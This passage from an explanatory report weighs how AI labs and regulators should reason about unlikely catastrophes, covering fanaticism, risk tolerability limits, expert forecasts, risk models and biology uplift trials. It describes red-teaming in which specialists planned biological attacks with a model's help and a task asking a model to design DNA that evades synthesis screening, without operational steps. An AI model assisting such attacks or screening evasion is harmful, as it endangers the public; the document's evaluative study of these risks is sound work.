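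### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The calculation with a trillion lives can justify almost anything. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over money, and the victim is nearly sure the threat is empty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and to Bostrom, shows that a probability of 10⁻¹² could still be enough to make someone who maximises expected value pay. At that probability, a threat to 10¹⁵ lives is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. If the victim becomes more sceptical, the mugger can threaten more lives.

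Safety engineers face a similar problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a risk assessment appear infinite. One important difference between warnings about AI and the mugger's threat is that testers can check many of the steps in a lab's threat model, whereas the mugger offers no evidence and picks whatever number is needed.

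Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a modest one. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can either save one life for certain or fund speculative physics research. The research has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many people live blissful lives as minds running on exotic matter. Expected value favours the research, a conclusion many people find absurd.

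Wilkinson defends the fanatical choice by arguing that the ways of avoiding it are worse. One problem is that they require refusing trades that look excellent. Suppose someone who can save one life for certain is offered a 99% chance of saving ten instead. Each later trade cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten. After about 1,400 trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who rejects that gamble has to say which trade they would have turned down.

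He also argues that people who avoid fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although nobody can affect that now. This would happen if they gave less weight to each extra good life as the total number of good lives grew.

His critics' position is strongly intuitive, and some of them would ignore any probability below a cutoff. That rule would be dangerous for an AI lab. A lab with a cutoff of one in a million could ignore a release that carried a 1-in-2-million risk. After a thousand such releases, it would have ignored a total risk of about 1 in 2,000.

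*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes replacing expected value with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Unlike expected value, this rule doesn't require paying whatever price is asked for a lottery ticket whose expected winnings are infinite. But it settles few of the choices a lab faces. A costly safeguard makes the worst outcome less likely but also rules out the best one, in which nothing goes wrong and the lab keeps its money, so dominance alone permits the lab either to buy the safeguard or to go without it.

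Much of this dispute concerns probabilities far smaller than 1 in 1,000. It matters to AI labs when they consider a single safeguard, because the probability that one filter on one model prevents a catastrophe can be minute even if catastrophe is fairly likely. The sensible response is to judge the safety programme as a whole, just as airlines judge maintenance as a whole rather than asking whether tightening one bolt on one plane will save lives.

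### Are the stakes really astronomical?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that reducing extinction risk is less valuable when the risk is higher, contrary to what most people would expect. Suppose humanity faces a 1-in-6 risk of extinction every century, forever. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive from five to six. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 every century, removing this century's risk would raise the expectation from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because the risk in later centuries remains. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point therefore gains a whole century when the risk is 1 in 1,000, but only about seven months when it is 1 in 6.

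The stakes are again astronomical if the risk is high now but will soon become very low, a claim Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, removing a 1-in-6 risk today would be worth about 1,700 centuries. He thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is poor. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad corrects three common errors in published calculations and again gets a value well below the leading estimates.

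A critic replies in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that nobody should be very confident that humanity won't last a billion years, so the case for a long future doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities. Uncertainty about the yearly extinction risk also strengthens the longtermist case. A constant risk of 0.1% a year implies about 1,000 more years on average, and 0.01% implies about 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, much more than the higher risk alone implies.

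This argument matters a great deal to philosophers who value the far future, but a lab can argue for precautions without settling it. Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, since it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices.

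### Probabilities without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be soundly estimated. They say a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events or a precise model, like the one a poker player can use, and AI risk has neither. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a restrictive policy could make catastrophe more likely.

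One reply to the Pascal's mugging objection is that many estimates of existential risk aren't tiny. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions estimates of 1 in 6 and nearly 1 in 5 for existential risk from all causes this century. The objection doesn't apply to probabilities that high, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask how the 1 in 6 estimate was reached.

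Their objection also applies to anyone who calls the risk negligible. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Very low estimates need especially good evidence, and AI has no long safety record to provide it.

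### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set limits on risk as well as weighing costs and benefits. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company must reduce an unacceptable risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on. A company may run a tolerable risk if it keeps that risk as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks usually need little further action.

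| Risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker in Britain | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public in Britain | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| One accident at a major British industrial site that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
| An aircraft failure that prevents safe flight and landing | No more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

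The aviation figure comes from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which also reports limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for the British nuclear industry.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is a legal standard in Britain. In a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine, the Court of Appeal said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner may refuse a measure only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore gives extra weight to safety, and more as the risk grows, though it has no formula for how much. It does not consider whether a particular company can afford the measure.

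At a 1-in-1,000 risk, the $8 billion safeguard costs 1.6 times its expected benefit, so someone going by expected value alone would reject it. Under ALARP, the company would probably still have to buy it, because that cost is hard to call grossly disproportionate when a million lives are at stake.

A risk can also be within the limit for individuals but over the limit for whole disasters. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, each of the world's 8 billion people has a 1-in-8-million yearly chance of dying in it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would class that individual risk as well within the broadly acceptable range. But the disaster is five times as likely as HSE's limit for a single event that kills 50 people, which is 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns that this limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, but an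 AI catastrophe poses the same problem of many deaths at once.

The older limits came from experience and public debate. HSE based its 50-death limit on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the danger barely tolerable after improvements. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft engineers started from the accident record. They set a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, then divided it among an assumed 100 failures that could each bring down a plane.

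AI developers have no such record, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. Others object that no public body has agreed on a limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI promoters talk of an arms race in place of an agreed limit, and use the terms of safety engineering without meeting its standards.

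Labs could copy an aviation rule that doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells designers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure that the failure isn't catastrophic. A lab could likewise refuse to release a model if the failure of any one safeguard would allow severe harm. It would have to go further for misuse, because attackers will look for ways to defeat several safeguards at once, and the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage.

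### Planning for the worst case

People who favour precaution want to act against a grave danger before anyone has shown that it is likely. The maximin rule, a strict form of precaution, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely any outcome is.

HSE accepts a little of this thinking. It believes society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". But it warns that planning around worst cases can mean planning, at great cost, for events that bear little resemblance to reality.

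The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong forms of the precautionary principle because action and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both. He sees a narrower role for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, where the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities and avoiding it requires giving up fairly little. AI meets the first condition and, on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the second. The labs and their critics disagree about the third. If a lab holds back, the worst case may be that an authoritarian state or a careless rival builds the same system first, in which case maximin no longer clearly favours holding back.

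### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help however likely a catastrophe turns out to be. They define resilience as a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, requirements to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks, whether or not the attackers have used AI.

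Some of their proposals still require an argument about probability. They favour releasing models openly so that defenders can use them, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone choosing that policy has to judge how likely superintelligence is.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting dangerous models gains little time, since openly available ones are only months behind. It notes that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear of helping criminals, and that online banking and shopping later came to depend on encryption. It also acknowledges that governments have been bad at building resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate.

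The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several premises of the case for resilience, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. If those premises are wrong, resilience may not protect against the worst outcomes. Better patching and hospital defences would limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they would not make it possible to recover from extinction.

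### The same model under different rules

Suppose the model in the first example brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and the $8 billion safeguard is still available. The right decision depends on both the probability and the rule.

| Rule | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Don't release | Release without the safeguard | Release without the safeguard |
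| HSE's 50-death limit, then ALARP | Don't release | Don't release | Release, perhaps without the safeguard |
| Maximin, if holding back is safe | Don't release | Don't release | Don't release |
| Resilience | Strengthen outside defences | Strengthen outside defences | Strengthen outside defences |

In the middle column, the expected harm of $10 billion is less than the benefit, so someone maximising expected value would release the model. HSE's limit would rule out release, because the risk is 1 in 2,000 even with the safeguard. If the limit tightened in proportion to the death toll, it would be 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths, and the model would fail in every column. Resilience doesn't settle whether to release the model.

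OpenAI's reasoning is closest to tolerability limits, except that it uses capability instead of probability. Its instruction to "sufficiently minimize" risk resembles the rule of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but HSE gives extra weight to safety, while OpenAI tells its advisers to keep their demands as non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, whereas HSE warns companies that a practice may be inadequate even if their whole industry follows it. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards is closer to precaution.

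Google DeepMind also sets limits by capability. xAI's ceiling on answers to restricted queries looks more like an aviation limit because it is a number, but it limits failed refusals rather than deaths. Meta's promise to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe is precautionary, but the word "uniquely" means that the decision also depends on rivals' models.

Anthropic has moved from precaution towards expected-value reasoning. Its original pledge to pause applied regardless of the benefits of continuing. Amodei now weighs the dangers of AI against its benefits and against what rivals would do without Anthropic, though he gives no figures.

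None of these companies bases release decisions on resilience, since most of the work of building it falls to governments, hospitals and software makers. Labs pay for some of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, because schools, power grids and small government agencies will still need help to defend themselves.

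## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

Most rules for dealing with an unlikely catastrophe require at least a rough estimate of its probability. Labs and governments can ask experts for their best guess. They can also build a risk model, which splits the catastrophe into parts that are easier to estimate and then combines the estimates.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked how likely future progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe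 disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous round, which had 2,778 participants. The 1,321 who answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). So the median doubled to 10% in about a year, while the mean hardly changed. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. Across three versions of the question, only 51% of researchers in the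 latest round gave 10% or more, so the median would have been below 10% if a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead.

Nobody knows whether the 90% who didn't reply are more or less worried than the people who did. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading labs, which now publish less in the venues it sampled.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. A 56-year gap between two similar questions suggests that many researchers don't have a settled view, and their estimates of extinction risk are unlikely to be any firmer.

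The result also depends on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most.

### Different questions

Other well-known estimates cover different events and periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions) tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in late 2025.

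Current and former lab employees have also given estimates. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports one from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Amodei gave his at an Axios event in September 2025.

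| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Tournament experts | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| The 272 experts | A catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
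| Amodei | Things going very badly | No limit | 25% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

If the risk were the same every year, Williams's figure would be about 33% a year, Hubinger's 1% or more, and the tournament experts' about 0.04%. Williams also assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, whereas the other forecasters presumably allowed for what governments and labs might do. A low figure may therefore reflect confidence that people will take precautions, in which case it does not justify dropping those precautions.

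The 272 experts were judging a much smaller event than extinction. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the definition's $100 billion threshold is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of its other threshold of one million deaths. An expert who expected very costly cybercrime could give a high probability without expecting mass deaths.

Forecasters who answer the same question still disagree widely. Seven people in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Months of argument did little to bring the experts' estimates closer to the superforecasters'.

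These disagreements affect how much a society should spend on safety. If the whole risk fell within the ten years that Jones's model covers, the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify almost no spending, because it is just above his break-even point, while the experts' 3% would justify spending more than a fifth of GDP every year.

Some people don't consider catastrophe unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Soares calls this "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one proposed route, an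 engineered virus, because so many of the physical steps in making one can go wrong.

Part of this dispute is about whether anyone will build superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening this decade, and a 90% chance that it would then kill everyone, puts the overall risk at 9%. Someone who reverses those numbers also gets 9%. The first person has a strong reason to oppose building superintelligence, while the second might be content with better safety research.

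### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

Narrower questions are more useful to a lab. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated the risk as things stood, then the risk if AI models had certain abilities, and then the risk if society also adopted certain safeguards.

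| Situation | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk | Minimum expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and have other listed abilities | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| The same abilities, with screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on models | 0.4% | 400 |

The experts thought that AI could multiply the risk by five, and that ordinary precautions could remove most of the increase. These estimates are more useful to a lab than a single probability of catastrophe because they show how much the lab and its government could reduce the risk by acting.

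Most forecasters didn't expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests for the study showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did. Taken at face value, their estimates implied that the risk had risen some way from 0.3% towards 1.5% before the study came out.

A follow-up gives a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict its result. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak in 2028.

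Forecasters had underestimated how soon a model would do well on a test, but the trial made them slightly less worried about the practical danger. This suggests that the weakest part of the original forecast was the link between a test score and an epidemic. Forecasters also thought that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, an outbreak would be only twice as likely. The range of their estimates narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so evidence about one step can reduce disagreement even when nobody can observe the final outcome.

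### How a risk model works

SaferAI, whose staff helped grade the labs' safety frameworks, has tried to replace a single overall guess with a chain of smaller estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Murray and colleagues set out in 2025. Modellers choose a scenario by deciding who attacks, what they attack and how. They then estimate how often attacks happen, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for attackers without AI assistance and then for attackers with it.

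Here is an invented example with three stages.

| Part of the model | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of passing stage 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of passing stage 2, after stage 1 | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of passing stage 3, after stage 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from each success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss each year | $200 million | $540 million |

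In the model, AI raises the number of attempted attacks from 200 to 360 a year and the chance that each succeeds from 10% to 15%. Because these increases multiply, successful attacks rise from 20 to 54 a year, and the expected loss is 2.7 times as high.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so modellers ask experts for a range as well as a best guess. For each probability, they fit a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value between 0% and 100% is. A computer picks one value from each curve, multiplies them to get a yearly loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss from each attack could each be half or twice the best guess, the total could be anywhere from an eighth of the central estimate to eight times as much, though the simulation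 would show that the extremes are unlikely.

SaferAI applied this method to AI-assisted cybercrime. Its modellers split attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They considered whether AI would bring in more attackers, let each attacker strike more often, make each stage likelier to succeed or increase the harm. To connect the risk model to real AI systems, they used two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with help from an AI that could solve the harder problems. They found that AI increased the risk for every type of attack, but the reasons differed between types.

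The evidence behind those estimates is uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that SaferAI developed nine scenarios but convened human experts for only one, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts. AI models now solve about 93% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so it no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models.

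Simulating experts with language models costs little, and some studies have found that the simulated estimates closely follow those of human experts. But the models may be repeating what people have written. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts extinction question. Their 10% estimate matches the median from the latest survey of researchers, but Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect training data, which includes published polls. Using AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular.

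### Turning capability thresholds into limits on risk

OpenAI doesn't attach a risk figure to its capability thresholds. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended setting limits for misuse in terms of expected harm. A lab would use such a limit to set its capability thresholds, but wouldn't decide whether to release a model based on a risk estimate alone.

In the invented example, attackers make 200 attempts a year and each success causes $10 million in damage, so a 10% success rate produces the existing annual loss of $200 million. If a regulator let a model add $100 million a year to that loss, and AI affected only the chance of success, the success rate could rise to 15%. The lab would then look for the test score at which attackers would succeed 15% of the time and use that score as its capability threshold.

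Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company. Currently, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on additional expected harm, OpenAI's is based on abilities, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5, but triggered no requirement under Anthropic's policy.

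Under the lowest proposed threshold, a lab would need stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole simulated attack at all. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand, because models succeed more often with more computing power. This rule includes no dollar figure and would still apply even if every estimate of harm were wrong.

They also estimate the harm, starting from worldwide cybercrime costs of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Their benchmark is $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. To keep the added harm below that, a lab would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

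That calculation supports only a rough conclusion. California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas the $68 billion is a yearly total, and about 73% of it comes from crimes such as phishing, most of them small. The inputs are assumptions that Anterola and colleagues chose for illustration, and they leave out any help that AI gives to defenders. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the extra low-skill crime, about $31 billion would remain. The estimated harm from public access exceeds the benchmark under a wide range of assumptions, but the result for access limited to vetted customers depends heavily on which assumptions a lab chooses.

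Anterola and colleagues decline to give a numerical limit for biology because the evidence is too thin to defend one. Most existing tests cover the stages where an attacker needs information, and there is little agreement on how to test the later, more physical stages. This is awkward for labs, since biological weapons are one of the main dangers their rules address.

### Can anyone check the numbers?

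In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict that cybercrime losses by 2031 will be about 52% higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. The $68 billion estimate is an increase of about 14%, but it concerns a single level of AI capability and compares it with a world without AI. People can eventually compare both figures with recorded losses, but they will find it hard to isolate AI's contribution because databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI helped to find or exploit them.

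Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes are much harder to score. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that modellers could check such forecasts only against the catastrophes they are trying to prevent. A good record on other questions is only indirect evidence, since someone who predicts elections or laboratory results well may be no better than anyone else at predicting extinction.

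The structure of a risk model can also be misleading. Most modellers treat their inputs as independent, but an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the chance of passing each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If these chances are independent, the average chance of passing all three stages is 12.5%. If they are always the same, either all 20% or all 80%, it is 26%. Modelling the connections between inputs takes a lot of work because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

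One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each effect depends on its causes. It can include defences and update its estimates as new evidence arrives. But an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them. Some people at the workshop doubted that the extra detail was useful when the data are so poor, since it can give "a false sense of accuracy".

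Risk models can cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so their estimates of the total risk may be too low. They usually assume that attackers and defenders behave in fixed ways, although both adapt, sometimes during a single attack. Modellers have no past cases of loss of control to help them choose which scenarios to include.

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, accept most of these criticisms. They reply that the models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict perfectly. Building a model makes people state their assumptions, and can show which stage matters most before anyone has settled on a number. Modellers can vary each input to see whether it changes the answer. They can also build several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, and check whether the models agree about which safeguards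 work best.

This reply is convincing when a lab wants to compare safeguards. In the invented example, a safeguard that halves the number of attempts cuts the expected loss by 50%, while one that lowers the chance of passing stage 3 from 50% to 40% cuts it by 20%. The first is better even if the true loss from each attack is ten times the estimate. But the expected yearly loss with AI would then be $5.4 billion instead of $540 million, and a lab that had promised to keep it under $1 billion would wrongly believe it had done so.

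## Capability tests and trials with people

Anyone who builds a risk model has to estimate how much an AI model would help an attacker. Preparedness teams try to measure this, starting with quick question sets and moving on to trials in which people work with a model for days or weeks.

### Questions, tasks and experts

A set of questions that a computer can mark is the easiest test to repeat on each new model. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026) estimates that the test cost $0.4 million to build, and that LAB-Bench, another biology test, cost $2.9 million. A question set may not stay useful for long, however. Within a year, Anthropic's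 Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on the virology test to comfortably above them.

Questions like these mostly test knowledge. In an agent task, testers give the model tools and a goal, and see how much of the work it can do by itself. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to design DNA fragments that could get past DNA suppliers' screening. The model did worse than two earlier Claude models, although it did well on Anthropic's other automated tests of whether a model could help with known weapons. Agent tasks are harder to build than questions, because testers need a realistic setting and a reliable way to mark the result. Anthropic dropped one older set of biology tasks because of problems with its instructions and marking.

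*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They did much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing the next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Each model tried each task only once, and the criteria follow what the scientists actually decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks.

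In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how useful the model is. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to plan a biological or chemical attack with Mythos Preview's help, and to rate that help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. The experts said it could compress weeks of reading into one session, but it also proposed needlessly complicated methods and failed to challenge bad ideas.

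Experts can judge whether an idea is new or workable, which is hard to score automatically, but their time is scarce and their ratings are subjective. Several experts found the model most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, and one warned that this might be because they couldn't spot its mistakes there.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these tests shows what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on that question. This is the Active Site trial whose result the superforecasters predicted better than the specialists did.

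The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could search the web and watch videos. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

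The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

The AI group did better in other ways. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (69%, compared with 55% for the internet group), and a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

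Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

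### What a null result can show

This trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a large effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead, with a success rate of 7.8%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

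The interval is also too wide for a lab to call its model safe or for a critic to call it dangerous. The earlier example was a risk with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. If that risk changed in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory, the expected toll with AI could be anywhere from 740 to 2,620.

The trial did rule out some of the more alarming possibilities, at least for the models of mid-2025. An effect of tenfold or more, which someone might have guessed from the models' test scores, now looks very unlikely for work of this kind. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. One of the trial's senior authors writes in METR's account that the trial also settled a long argument about how well novices do without AI, so a future trial will be easier to interpret.

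One explanation for the null result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing the work. If that is the main barrier, better chatbots may not change much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They work at SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, and did the analysis with the think-tank RAND.

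They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%, so laboratory skill seemed to be the problem. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method. If only those 29 are counted, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41%.

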